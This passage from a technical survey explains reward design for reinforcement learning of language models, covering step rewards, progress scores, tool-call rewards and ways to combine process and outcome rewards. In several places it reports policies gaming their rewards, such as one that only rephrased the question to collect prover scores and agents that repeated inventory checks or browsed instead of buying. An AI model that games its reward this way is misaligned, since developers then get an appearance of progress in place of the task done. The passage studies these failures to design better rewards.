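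In the earlier pencil rollout, the policy wrote "20 + 3 = 24" and then corrected it. If the potential is the chance of success, it starts at 80% and is 80%, 95%, 10% and 99% after successive steps. The added rewards are therefore 0, +0.15, −0.85 and +0.89, followed by −0.99 when the rollout ends and its potential drops to zero. They sum to −0.80. A rollout that never makes the mistake also gets −0.80, so the policy gains no extra reward by making an error in order to correct it.

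Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: any change to the reward that is neither potential-based nor a rescaling of the original can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer without specific knowledge of the environment therefore has no other safe choice. They traced several known failures of added rewards to this cause. In a well-known case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for moving towards its destination and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap. A potential-based reward would also have subtracted reward when the agent rode away, so a full lap would have earned nothing.

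For text, the condition at the end of the rollout is the main constraint. The state is everything written so far, so it never recurs, and any set of step scores can be written as differences in a potential, the running total of the scores. Summing raw scores fails the end condition because this total must end at the same value for every solution, but it ends at 4.5 for one and 6.0 for another. To satisfy the theorem, the designer would have to subtract the total at the end, which removes everything the scores added to the return, including the reward for length.

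Step rewards of this kind can still speed up learning. From any state $s$ onwards, the added rewards sum to $-\Phi(s)$, so a step taken there gets the final reward minus the potential. If the potential is the chance of success, this difference measures how much better the rollout turned out than expected at that point. In the example, the multiplication gets 1 − 0.80 = +0.20 and the correction gets 1 − 0.10 = +0.90. The value model in PPO has the same role. An accurate potential reduces noise in the updates but does not change the average update, so the policy still has to reach the correct answer some of the time.

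The theorem covers only the best possible policy, not the policy that a finite training run produces. It also assumes that each step's return includes all later rewards, whereas several recent methods credit a step only with its own score.

### Rewarding progress

*Rewarding Progress* uses one of these methods, with the prover-based progress scores described earlier. For a policy $\pi$ and a prover $\mu$, training pushes each step $a$ in state $s$ with the strength

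$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

The first term is the policy's own chance of success after the step, which outcome rewards already estimate. The second is the change the step makes in the prover's chance of success, weighted by $\alpha$.

Progress is the change in the prover's chance of success, which serves as the potential. If each step were also credited with all later progress, the sum would telescope to the final result minus the prover's chance of success before the step, which is the ordinary outcome reward with a different baseline. The extra term has an effect only because each step is credited with its own change alone. For the same reason, the 1999 theorem does not guarantee that the term leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

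This can matter when the policy and the prover have different strengths. Suppose a short method gives the policy a 90% chance of success and the prover a 30% chance, while a longer one gives them 80% and 60%. The prover's chance before the step is the same for both methods, so we can leave it out of the comparison. With $\alpha$ at 1, the longer method scores 1.4 and the short one 1.2, although the longer one is worse for the policy. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the short method scores higher, at 0.96 to 0.92.

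Using the policy as its own prover adds no information. The two terms become $(1+\alpha)Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ minus an amount that depends only on the state, so on average the update is the same as with outcome rewards, only larger. Very weak and very strong provers also help little, because they show almost no progress at any step.

A prover of medium strength can be made from the policy itself, by letting it try $K$ times and counting a success if any attempt is right. If the policy succeeds with probability $Q$, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q)^K$. Here is how well it separates two steps after which the policy has a 10% and a 20% chance:

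| Attempts | Chance after the first step | Chance after the second step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 4 | 34% | 59% | 25 points |
| 32 | 97% | 99.9% | 3 points |

The theoretical analysis in *Rewarding Progress* is consistent with this. Its lower bound on the policy's improvement grows when the prover's progress scores vary more between the policy's possible steps, and falls when the steps that are good for the prover differ too much from those that are good for the policy. In search experiments with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

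For reinforcement learning, the team trained verifiers to predict progress and used them to train Gemma models with two and nine billion parameters. Both models were more than 7% more accurate on MATH than when trained with an ORM, and they matched the ORM's result with five to six times fewer samples. The two-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies, although it became weaker than the policy within a few updates.

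When each model had up to 128 attempts at a problem, the chance that at least one was correct was also more than 7% higher after training with progress rewards than after training on the ORM. With 64 or more attempts, the ORM-trained model did worse than the model before reinforcement learning, probably because its attempts had become too similar. Rewarding progress makes useful steps more likely even in failed rollouts, and this seems to have preserved more variety.

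When the reward was the prover's chance of success after a step, without subtracting its chance before the step, the policy learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. A strong prover succeeds almost as often after a restatement of the question as after real work, so every restatement earned a high score. Summed PRM scores have the same problem, and subtracting the previous value removes it.

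### PRIME and SPRO

Training a progress verifier takes many extra rollouts. Two methods from 2025 avoid this by computing step rewards from the implicit rewards described earlier, which are log-ratios of two language models' probabilities.

In *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe PRIME, which trains a separate reward model to predict whether rollouts are right or wrong and keeps updating it during reinforcement learning. The log-ratio between this model and a reference model gives a reward for every token. PRIME normalises these rewards over the whole group and combines them with the outcome reward. No one has to label steps, and the reward model adapts as the policy changes, but PRIME has to train another large model and keep it in memory.

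*Stop Summation* included a PRIME-trained model among its baselines. That model averaged 48.9% on the five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for Cheng's run with only verifiable rewards. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but their training differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of the value of PRIME's step rewards.

The second method, SPRO, removes the separate reward model and uses the policy instead. At token $t$ of rollout $i$, it adds up the log-ratios so far:

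$$C_{i,t} = \sum_{j \le t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,j} \mid x, y_{i,<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,j} \mid x, y_{i,<j})}$$

It then subtracts the average of $C$ at the same position over all rollouts that reach it, and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Suppose one of four rollouts has ended and the others have $C$ values of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 at this token. The average is 0.1, so the adjustments are +0.3, 0 and −0.3. If only one rollout is left, its $C$ equals the average and it gets no adjustment, so a rollout gains nothing by running longer than the others.

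The argument for SPRO starts from a theorem that every language model is optimal for some reward. As with other implicit rewards, this does not make the scores accurate. The policy and the reference model are identical at the start of training, so all adjustments are zero. Later, the adjustments are higher for text that training has already made more likely. They amplify what the policy has learned from outcomes, including its mistakes, and add no independent judgement of a step. They also have the opposite sign to the KL penalty in RLHF, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference model.

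The reported results are nevertheless good. After 432 training steps, the averages over seven benchmarks in mathematics and code were:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 32.3% |
| PRIME | 33.4% |
| SPRO | 36.6% |

Most of SPRO's lead over GRPO comes from mathematics. On the two coding benchmarks it was only 0.6 and 1.3 points ahead. Wu, Liang and colleagues also report that SPRO reached the same accuracy with 29% of GRPO's GPU time and 15% of PRIME's, and that its responses were nearly a third shorter than GRPO's. They measured more variety in the policy's outputs than with PRIME, although a signal that amplifies existing preferences might be expected to reduce variety.

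In SPRO, as in *Stop Summation*, whether training worked depended on how the algorithm aggregated and compared the scores. When the team used the policy's log-ratios with PRIME's normalisation, accuracy fell from 35.6% at step 120 to 11.4% at step 160. Adding up the log-ratios over the rollout delayed the collapse until about step 412. Only the full method, which also compares rollouts at the same position, kept improving, and it reached 39.9% at step 596.

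### DM-PRM

A step reward can also come from a general model that has had no training on the task. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, use a commercial model, Jev 1.13, that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. Their method, DM-PRM, gives it the log of a rollout and asks of each step whether it made progress towards completing the task. No further training of the scorer takes place. If the answer for step $k$ of rollout $i$ is $p_{i,k}$, the advantage becomes

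$$A_{i,k} = A^{\text{RL}}_{i,k} + w\,\frac{p_{i,k} - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 0.1)}$$

Here $A^{\text{RL}}$ is the advantage from GRPO or another method, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the answers in the group, and $w$ is a weight. The lower limit of 0.1 keeps tiny differences from becoming large rewards when all the answers are similar.

Suppose the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.25. A step with a probability of 0.8 gets $+2w$, and one with a probability of 0.05 gets $-w$. Steps receive these rewards even if every rollout fails, when GRPO would provide no training signal for the task. In the first round, every rollout failed on 9 of the 16 tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and on 14 of 16 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one group of failed attempts, going to the fridge, opening it and taking the potato all scored high, while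 actions that had no effect scored near zero.

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Fan's team added DM-PRM to GRPO and to two methods, GiGPO and GraphGPO, that already estimate step advantages by comparing rollouts that pass through the same states. The success rates after 150 rounds were:

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
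| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

DM-PRM's gain over GRPO was 23.7 points in familiar rooms, 29.2 in new ones and 13.1 on WebShop. The gain was much smaller where the base method already had a step signal, which suggests that the signals partly overlap. DM-PRM also lowered some results. With GiGPO, success on ALFWorld tasks with two objects fell from 81.1% to 67.8%. One possible reason is that the question includes an instruction not to count returns to a searched place without a reason, and these tasks often require going back.

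On WebShop, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so buying gets low scores and searching gets high ones. When the baseline was one average for all steps, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues therefore compared each action only with others of its kind, such as one purchase with other purchases. If three purchases score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 and the overall mean is 0.5, subtracting the overall mean penalises all three. Subtracting their own mean of 0.2 instead gives the third a positive credit. The agent can then learn which product to buy from the step scores, but it has to learn from the outcome reward that buying is necessary.

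Replacing the model's answers with a simple rule showed that the quality of the scores mattered too. The rule scored an action 1 if it was valid, had an effect and was not a repeat, and 0 otherwise. After 60 rounds, success in familiar rooms was 11.4% with the rule, 37.1% with GRPO alone and 72.1% with DM-PRM. Under the rule, the agent increasingly looked around and checked its inventory, which counted as having an effect but did not help with the task. Each figure comes from a single run, although the differences are large.

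Scoring all 128 rollouts in a round took about ten seconds and cost about 12 cents, and the ALFWorld runs finished sooner than with GRPO because successful episodes were shorter. But the scorer is closed, and Fan's team does not know what data it was trained on. Its input also includes whether the episode succeeded. The team checked whether the scores merely repeated that result, and found that actions without effect scored the same in successful and failed episodes. The scorer's instructions for ALFWorld specify which kinds of action count as progress, so some of the task knowledge comes from the people who wrote them.

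DM-PRM credits each step only for its own score, and Fan and colleagues state that this is not potential-based shaping and can change which policy training converges to. As a safeguard, they rely on the wording of the question the model answers, under which an idle or repeated action should not count as progress. This works only if the model's judgements stay accurate as the policy learns, and the evidence so far comes from two benchmarks and one small policy.

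## Rewarding tool calls

A tool call gives a grader more to check than a line of reasoning does, because it follows a fixed format, the developer knows which tools exist, and the tool returns either a result or an error. A program can therefore assess much of a call without a PRM. These checks do not show whether the call helped with the task, and recent reward designs differ mainly in how they handle this.

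### What makes a call good

Take an assistant that can search for flights, trains and hotels. A user wants to fly from Edinburgh to Oslo on 3 May 2027, and the right call is:

`search_flights(from="EDI", to="OSL", date="2027-05-03")`

Models usually write such calls in JSON, a text format for structured data, and a surrounding program runs them. Each tool has a schema, a formal description of the arguments it takes and their types. A good call has all of these properties:

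| Property | How to check it | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| It parses | Read the text as JSON in the required format | A program |
| The tool exists | Look up the name in the list of tools | A program |
| The arguments are valid | Compare their names and types with the schema | A program |
| The arguments are right | Compare their values with a reference call or the user's request | A reference answer or a judge |
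| It executes | Run it and look for an error | A program and a working tool |
| The task requires it | Compare success with and without the tool | An answer key and extra rollouts, or a judge |
| It does not repeat an earlier call | Compare it with the calls so far | A program, and a judge for justified repeats |
| The agent uses its result | Look for the result's influence on later steps | Mostly a judge |

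The first three checks are reliable and take little compute. A program can reject a call to `find_flights` if no such tool exists, but it can't detect from the schema that the call has a March date when the user asked for May.

Whether a tool call runs without error is an imperfect sign of its quality. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 1,000 small software environments, such as shops and calendars, for training agents. One judge model found bugs in 74% of a sample of these environments and another found bugs in 83%, so an error may come from the environment rather than the agent's call. A successful call may also be wrong. In one case, a tool error led the agent to duplicate an event and add a session to the duplicate. These calls succeeded, but the event the user meant did not change.

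An exact repeat of a tool call is easy to detect, but repeating a call makes sense after a timeout or when the data may have changed. The hardest property to check is whether the agent used the result. If a search for the director of *Jaws* returns Steven Spielberg and the next query contains his name, the agent probably used the result. But an agent can also copy a name without relying on it, and an empty result can be useful because it rules something out.

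### Scoring a call against a reference

A program can also check the argument values if it has a reference call to compare them with. *MATCH* (2026) distinguishes three ways of turning this comparison into a reward. Tool-N1 gives a single yes-or-no reward, ToolRL adds up partial credit, and Tool-Zero changes how strict the comparison is as training proceeds.

*SpaceTools* (2025) uses a yes-or-no reward for tool calls as a baseline. The developers recorded Claude solving tasks with tools and cut each recording of $T$ turns into $T$ training examples. In each example, the model is given the history so far and produces the next turn. A tool call earns 1 if its format, tool name and arguments all match the recording, and 0 otherwise, so no tool has to run during training.

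Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, give partial credit instead. Let $N$ be the set of tool names in the reference and $\hat N$ the set in the policy's output. For reference call $j$, let $K_j$ be its argument names and $\hat K_j$ those of the matching predicted call. The match score is

$$S = \frac{|N \cap \hat N|}{|N \cup \hat N|} + \sum_j \frac{|K_j \cap \hat K_j|}{|K_j \cup \hat K_j|} + \sum_j \sum_{k \in K_j} \mathbb{1}[\text{value of } k \text{ is right}]$$

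The three terms cover tool names, argument names and argument values. The highest possible score, $S_{\max}$, is 1 plus the number of reference calls plus the number of their arguments. If there are several calls, the algorithm pairs predictions with references to get the highest total score, $S$. The reward is $6S/S_{\max} - 3$, plus 1 if the output has all the required parts in the right order, so it ranges from −3 to 4.

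The flight search has one call and three arguments, so $S_{\max}$ is 5. Five possible attempts, all in the right format, would score as follows:

| Attempt | Tool name | Argument names | Argument values | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Wrong date | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Date left out | 1 | 2/3 | 2 | 2.4 |
| `day` instead of `date` | 1 | 2/4 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Wrong date and wrong destination | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

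Suppose GRPO samples the four faulty attempts as a group. A reward for exact matches would give them all the same score, and the policy would learn nothing. With partial credit, their advantages are +1.27, +0.35, −0.12 and −1.50, so the update makes the least faulty call more likely, even though it searches for the wrong day. If a correct call replaces the last attempt in the group, the advantage of the wrong-date call drops to −0.07, which is still a very small penalty for a call that returns useless flights.

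The formula also does not penalise some errors. It compares sets of tool names, so making the correct call twice does not lower the reward. An unnecessary hotel search alongside the correct call, however, would lower the first term to 1/2 and the reward to 3.4.

### What ToolRL's experiments found

Qian's team trained small models with GRPO on 4,000 examples, with four attempts at each. They too cut longer tasks into single turns. The main test was the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard (BFCL), which includes single calls, multi-turn tasks and requests that none of the available tools can serve. Overall accuracy was:

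| Model | Untrained | SFT, same examples | PPO, same reward | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4% | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0% | 42.0% | 51.2% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 36.5% | 46.7% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 44.2% | 43.0% | 44.1% |

GRPO was clearly better than SFT for the Qwen models, but not for Llama. Accuracy on multi-turn tasks remained very low, at below 4% for three of the models and 18.1% for the 7B model. This may be partly because every training example continued from a correct history, so the policy was never trained to continue from its own mistakes.

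The training carried over to Bamboogle, a set of questions to answer with a web search tool. Bamboogle has no reference tool calls, and only the final answer counts. The smallest Qwen model improved from 20.8% to 44.0%, and the 7B model from 69.6% to 72.0%, with fewer than two searches per question on average.

The team then varied the reward, with these results on BFCL:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
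|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Tool and argument names must match exactly | 40.7% | 52.1% | 39.8% |
| Everything must match exactly | 36.7% | 51.4% | 36.0% |
| Equal maximum for correctness and format | 39.5% | 51.8% | 42.5% |
| Gradual shift of weight from format to correctness | 45.7% | 53.8% | 46.9% |
| Abrupt shift from format to correctness | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.3% |
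| Added reward for longer reasoning | 33.2% | 48.9% | 45.0% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that partial credit gives the policy a richer signal. The detailed scores suggest that it helped the models in different ways. When the reward required an exact match, Llama became much worse at writing calls. Its accuracy on tests that compare a call's structure with a reference fell from 74.4% to 52.0%, while the smallest Qwen model's fell only from 78.0% to 76.4%. The Qwen model's largest loss was on requests for which no tool was suitable. It correctly made no call in 56.4% of these cases with the full reward design, but in only 12.2% with exact matching.

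The length reward increased in proportion to the length of the policy's reasoning, up to 512 tokens. Responses mostly grew longer, but accuracy fell for both Qwen models. With this reward, the smaller one recognised only 4.5% of the requests that needed no tool.

### Stopping at the first malformed call

ToolRL's reward needs a reference for every call. Wang and colleagues use only programmatic checks on the calls, and a separate judgement of whether the whole task succeeded. Their agents have two basic tools, one that lists what the environment offers and one that calls an item on the list. After each turn, a program checks that:

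- the turn contains some reasoning;
- the tool exists, and its arguments are valid JSON that fits the schema;
- the agent requested the list exactly once, before anything else;
- an agent that takes several turns makes at least one successful call besides the list request.

A violation ends the rollout immediately with a reward of −1. A server error also ends it, but with a reward of 0. If the rollout finishes normally, the reward is 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 for a failure.

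Suppose one of four rollouts completes the task, two fail and one makes a malformed call. Their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and −1, and their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the malformed call earned 0, like any other failure, all three unsuccessful rollouts would get −0.58. The penalty therefore distinguishes the malformed call from the other failures. It also provides a training signal when no rollout succeeds. With three ordinary failures and one malformed call, the advantages are +0.58 for each ordinary failure and −1.73 for the malformed call, so GRPO reinforces three failed attempts merely because their calls were well formed.

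Malformed calls quickly became rare with the format reward. Without it, more than 20% of rollouts still had format errors after 50 training steps, and the share of completed tasks levelled off below 40%. Stopping early also shortened the average rollout time by about 27%. These results come from the training environments. On BFCL, full training raised an eight-billion-parameter model from 53.8% to 65.9%, but this gain reflects the new environments and task rewards as well as the call checks.

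The same model's score fell from 76.4% to 70.8% on the part of BFCL that tests whether a model invents calls when it should refrain. Wang and colleagues suspect that the format reward caused the drop, because it encourages tool use and penalises refusals. The 4B and 14B models' scores on that test changed by less than half a point.

### Scoring a whole set of calls

Some tasks require a set of calls in no particular order. In *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026) trained a model to assess whether a gene causes a disease. This supervisor model sends scientific articles to six specialist models, each of which looks for one kind of evidence, such as results from animal studies. Each call pairs a specialist with an article. The reference set of calls comes from the records of expert panels that follow an official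 procedure.

The reward uses the F1 score between the two sets. If $C$ is the set of calls made and $C^*$ the reference set, then

$$s = \frac{2\,|C \cap C^*|}{|C| + |C^*|}, \qquad R = 8s^3 - 4 - 0.5\,n$$

where $n$ is the number of malformed call blocks, and the result may not leave the range from −4 to 4. A call counts as a match only if both the specialist and the arguments are right. Unlike ToolRL's formula, this one penalises every surplus call.

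Suppose the reference has four calls. A supervisor that makes all four plus an extra one has an F1 of 0.89 and a reward of 1.62. If only three of its five calls match, F1 falls to 0.67 and the reward to −1.63. One malformed block lowers the reward further, to −2.13. Because F1 is cubed, the reward stays very low until most of the calls are right, which gives much less partial credit than ToolRL does.

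The team compared training on the final classification alone with training on an equal mix of that reward and the call reward. The results on 220 test cases were:

| Supervisor and training | Right classification | Exactly the right calls | F1 of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, outcome only | 78.6% | 11.4% | 0.383 |
| 1.7B, outcome and calls | 75.0% | 39.5% | 0.485 |
| 4B, outcome only | 73.2% | 8.2% | 0.479 |
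| 4B, outcome and calls | 73.2% | 45.5% | 0.588 |
| 8B, outcome only | 70.5% | 12.7% | 0.426 |
| 8B, outcome and calls | 71.8% | 45.9% | 0.611 |

The call reward greatly improved the calls but had no clear effect on the classifications, whose scores have standard errors of about three points each. The abstract gives 75.0% for the 4B supervisor with both rewards, but that figure also involves fine-tuned specialists. Training on outcomes alone made the calls slightly worse than the untrained model's in all three cases.

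A classification can be right even when some of the evidence is missing. For one gene, two kinds of evidence were relevant, and a single model trained to do the whole task without specialists found only one of them but still gave the right classification. Clinicians have to review the evidence and update it later, so finding both kinds matters even when the classification is right. Lee's team therefore has a stronger reason to match a reference than a developer who only wants the right answer.

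### Rewarding calls that help

None of these rewards directly measures whether the task required a call. The simplest way to discourage unnecessary calls is to penalise every call, and *MATCH* lists OTC-PO as a method that does this. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of OTC-PO used 1.05 calls per question, against 4.51 for Search-R1, and answered slightly more accurately. The two had different training recipes, however. The penalty also applies to useful calls, so if it is large, a model can get a higher reward by guessing than by calling a tool.

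*ToolVision* (2026), which trains models to use visual tools, measures how much each question requires tools before reinforcement learning starts. It samples answers to each question with and without them. If the model answered a question correctly in two of 16 attempts without tools and ten of 16 with them, successful tool use on that question would earn extra reward. If the model does equally well without tools, the reward doesn't favour a call, and a penalty for overuse still applies. This method requires many rollouts per question but no judge. Because the measurement is made before training, a question that needed a tool then may not need one later.

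Li and colleagues use the model's own probabilities as a sign of whether a tool call was useful. The entropy of a prediction over possible next tokens $v$ is $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$. It is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.33 when their probabilities are 90% and 10%. They average the entropy over the reasoning just before a call, and again over the reasoning just after its result. If the average falls, the call has reduced the model's uncertainty.

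In a pilot study, GPT-4o-mini labelled each tool call as useful or not. For a model based on Qwen3-8B, entropy fell by 0.025 on average after useful calls and rose by 0.019 after the others. In search tasks with a Llama model, however, entropy rose very slightly even after useful calls.

The team built two rewards from this signal. Let $F$ measure how well the final answer matches the correct one, $n$ the number of calls and $m$ the number that reduced entropy:

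- The sparse version gives the whole rollout $F \cdot m/n$, or just $F$ if it contains no calls.
- The dense version gives each call $F(1+\alpha)$ if it reduced entropy and $F$ if it did not.

If the answer is perfect and three of the four calls reduced entropy, the sparse reward is 0.75. Leaving out the call that didn't reduce entropy raises the reward to 1, but so does answering without any calls. The dense version does not penalise extra calls. Both versions give no reward for a wrong answer, so they don't reward the certainty that a misleading search result can produce when it leads the model to one.

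| Model and reward | Average accuracy | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 38.9% | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sparse | 37.8% | 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, dense | 42.4% | 3.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 36.4% | 2.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sparse | 36.4% | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, dense | 39.0% | 3.60 |

The sparse reward cut tool calls by 17–18% compared with GRPO. The paper reports a cut of 72% against the average of its baselines, but by its results table the cut is 35% for Qwen and 48% for Llama. The dense reward raised accuracy and roughly doubled the number of calls. For Qwen, the whole accuracy gain came from the two small AIME test sets, and its average on the three search benchmarks was the same as GRPO's.

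Training on the signal also made it less informative. In a later test on harder search tasks, the Qwen3-8B model before reinforcement learning showed an average drop in entropy of 0.003 after poor calls and 0.025 after useful ones. After training with the sparse reward, the drops were 0.041 and 0.067, so poor calls reduced entropy by more than useful calls had before training. The share of useful calls rose from 14.0% to 16.4% with the sparse reward and 18.5% with the dense one, much less than one would expect from the entropy changes alone.

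### Rewarding planning, tool creation and execution

Some agents write their own tools as small programs and store them for later tasks. Feng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SEARL*, reward several parts of this process, in addition to 1 for a correct final answer:

- a plan that a program can parse into a complete sequence of subtasks;
- a new tool that meets the requirements for registration;
- a call that executes and returns valid output;
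- output in the required format.

A program can make all these checks, but a bad plan or a useless tool can still pass them. For example, a tool that returns its input unchanged could be registered and executed successfully. To limit this, Feng's team penalised redundant calls and failed attempts to create tools. At the end of each training round, the team also kept only the new tools from the rollouts with the highest rewards.

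The advantage has two parts. One compares the total reward of whole rollouts, as GRPO does. The other compares steps that use the same tool, so a database query is compared with other queries to that database, not with a calculation. DM-PRM's separate baselines for searches and purchases had a similar purpose.

SEARL scored higher than GRPO on HotpotQA (33.5% to 21.5%) and Bamboogle (30.4% to 16.0%), but lower on MATH-500 (68.2% to 73.6%). Feng and colleagues suggest that building tools hinders performance on simple problems. Removing the step rewards noticeably lowered the scores, and removing the comparison by tool lowered them more on most benchmarks. The team acknowledges that many of the tools were trivial and that the reward may still encourage superficial reward hacking.

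*ToolOmni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that has to find suitable tools among more than 10,000 before it can use them, and it rewards finding tools and executing the task separately. The reward for finding tools is the share of the reference tools that the agent's searches return, multiplied by the share of the retrieved tools that it then selects. A program can rarely check whether an agent uses a result, but it can here because the result is a list from which the agent has to choose. The algorithm also computes a separate advantage for each phase, so a failed execution does not count against a good search.

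### When several calls are right

Matching a reference works best when there is only one sensible call. After finding Spielberg, the *Jaws* agent needs his date of birth. If the reference query is "Steven Spielberg date of birth", "when was Steven Spielberg born" should work just as well, but an exact match gives it 0. ToolRL's partial credit does not solve this. The paraphrase gets 1 point for the tool name, 1 for the argument name and 0 for the value, so its total reward is 2.0 out of 4, the same as for a query about the release date of *Jaws*.

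The error of penalising a paraphrase does not average out over more rollouts, unlike the unfair penalties that outcome rewards give to correct steps. The reference is the same every time, so the policy learns to avoid the paraphrase when it could use the reference wording instead. The same problem affects whole sequences of calls. For example, an agent could be penalised for asking directly who was president when Spielberg was born, because this skips a step in the reference.

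A program can fix some of this by converting dates and airport codes to a standard form before comparing them, ignoring the order of independent calls, or accepting any of several references. A more general solution is to check what the calls achieved. Wang and colleagues compare the environment's database before and after the rollout, so any sequence of calls that makes the right changes can succeed.

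Such a check can still be too strict. In one of their cases, an agent tried to create a routine, the environment behaved imperfectly, and the database looked the same before and after. A program that checked for a change would have reported a failure, although the full record showed that the agent had succeeded. The team therefore gives a judge both the program's findings and the record. On BFCL, the eight-billion-parameter model reached 65.9% after training with this combination, compared with 60.0% with the program alone and 55.5% with a judge given only the record. The judge also adds noise. When GPT-5.1 assessed 100 rollouts five times each, its verdicts were inconsistent on 9.2% of them.

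### Preference pairs for tool calls

A developer can also train on tool calls with DPO by pairing a good call with a bad one made in the same context. Suppose the *Jaws* agent has just found Spielberg's name. The chosen call is `search(query="Steven Spielberg date of birth")`, and the rejected one is `get_birthday(person="Steven Spielberg")`, which uses a tool that does not exist. As in Step-DPO, shared text drops out of the loss, so if two flight searches differ only in a final date argument, the loss depends only on the dates.

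Each output should end with the call, before the tool's reply. The pairs can come from several sources:

- **Programmatic checks.** The policy writes several calls for the same context, and a program separates the valid ones from those that name missing tools or break the schema. This is cheap, but a valid call is not necessarily a good one.
- **Reference scores.** A formula such as ToolRL's ranks the candidates, and a minimum gap excludes pairs that are nearly equal.
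- **Failed branches.** The agent continues several times from each candidate call, and the call that leads to success more often becomes the chosen one, much as in *PRO-Step*'s tree search.
- **Repaired steps.** After a failed call, the policy or another model writes a corrected version, which becomes the chosen call.

Repaired steps can teach the policy to avoid an error or to recover from it, depending on where the context ends. If the context ends before the failed call, the policy learns avoidance. To teach recovery, the context can include the failed call and the error message, with the corrected call preferred over a repeat of the mistake. The loss then does not directly make the original error more likely, because that error is part of the shared context. The risk with repairs is that a model that has seen the error message or a grader's feedback may write something the policy would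 rarely write without it, as happened with *PRO-Step*'s regenerated steps.

Preference pairs can also train the model to decide whether to call a tool. When the model can answer correctly without a search, the chosen output can be a direct reply and the rejected output one that searches anyway. If the dataset only pairs valid calls with invalid ones, it has no examples that teach the policy to answer without a tool.

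Using an invented function such as `get_birthday` as the rejected example in a preference pair may not stop the policy from inventing `lookup_birthday`. Preference pairs also penalise valid alternatives if the developer treats every call that differs from the reference as bad. It is safer to reject only calls that fail a check or repeatedly lead to failure.

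## Combining step rewards with the outcome reward

Most systems that score steps also score the final result, so the developer has to decide how to combine the two scores. The choice matters most when one score is high and the other is low, as when a rollout contains a well-ordered series of searches but ends in a wrong answer. Many methods first reduce the step scores to a single process score for the rollout, such as their average.

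### A sum and a gate on the same four rollouts

The simplest combination is a weighted sum. The reward is $o + wp$, where $o$ is the outcome reward of 1 or 0, $p$ is a process score between 0 and 1, and $w$ is a weight. The main alternative is a gate, which counts the process score only when the answer is right. The reward is then $o + w\,o\,p$, so every wrong answer gets 0.

Suppose the *Jaws* agent makes four attempts, two with the right answer and two with a wrong one. In each pair, one attempt is clean, with no needless searches ($p = 1$), and the other is messy, with repeated and irrelevant ones ($p = 0$). With $w$ at 0.5, GRPO produces these advantages:

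| Rollout | Outcome only | Sum: reward | Sum: advantage | Gate: reward | Gate: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clean | +1 | 1.5 | +1.34 | 1.5 | +1.35 |
| Right and messy | +1 | 1.0 | +0.45 | 1.0 | +0.58 |
| Wrong and clean | −1 | 0.5 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.96 |
| Wrong and messy | −1 | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.96 |

The two methods treat the right answers almost alike. They differ on the wrong but clean attempt, which the sum penalises less than half as much as the gate does. The smaller penalty is reasonable if the searches were good and the agent only misread the last result. But the sum ranks right answers above wrong ones only if the weight is below 1. At 1, the wrong but clean attempt ties with the right but messy one, and above 1 it gets a higher reward. Under the gate, no positive weight can reverse the order.

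Suppose all four attempts are wrong, two clean and two messy. The sum gives rewards of $w$, $w$, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both $w/2$, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The weight cancels out, so a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 10. On problems that the policy cannot yet solve, GRPO with a sum therefore trains on the process score alone. Under the gate, all four rewards are 0 and the group contributes nothing.

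A developer can preserve the weight's effect by not dividing by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages $\pm w/2$. Alternatively, they can normalise the outcome and process scores separately and then apply the weight.

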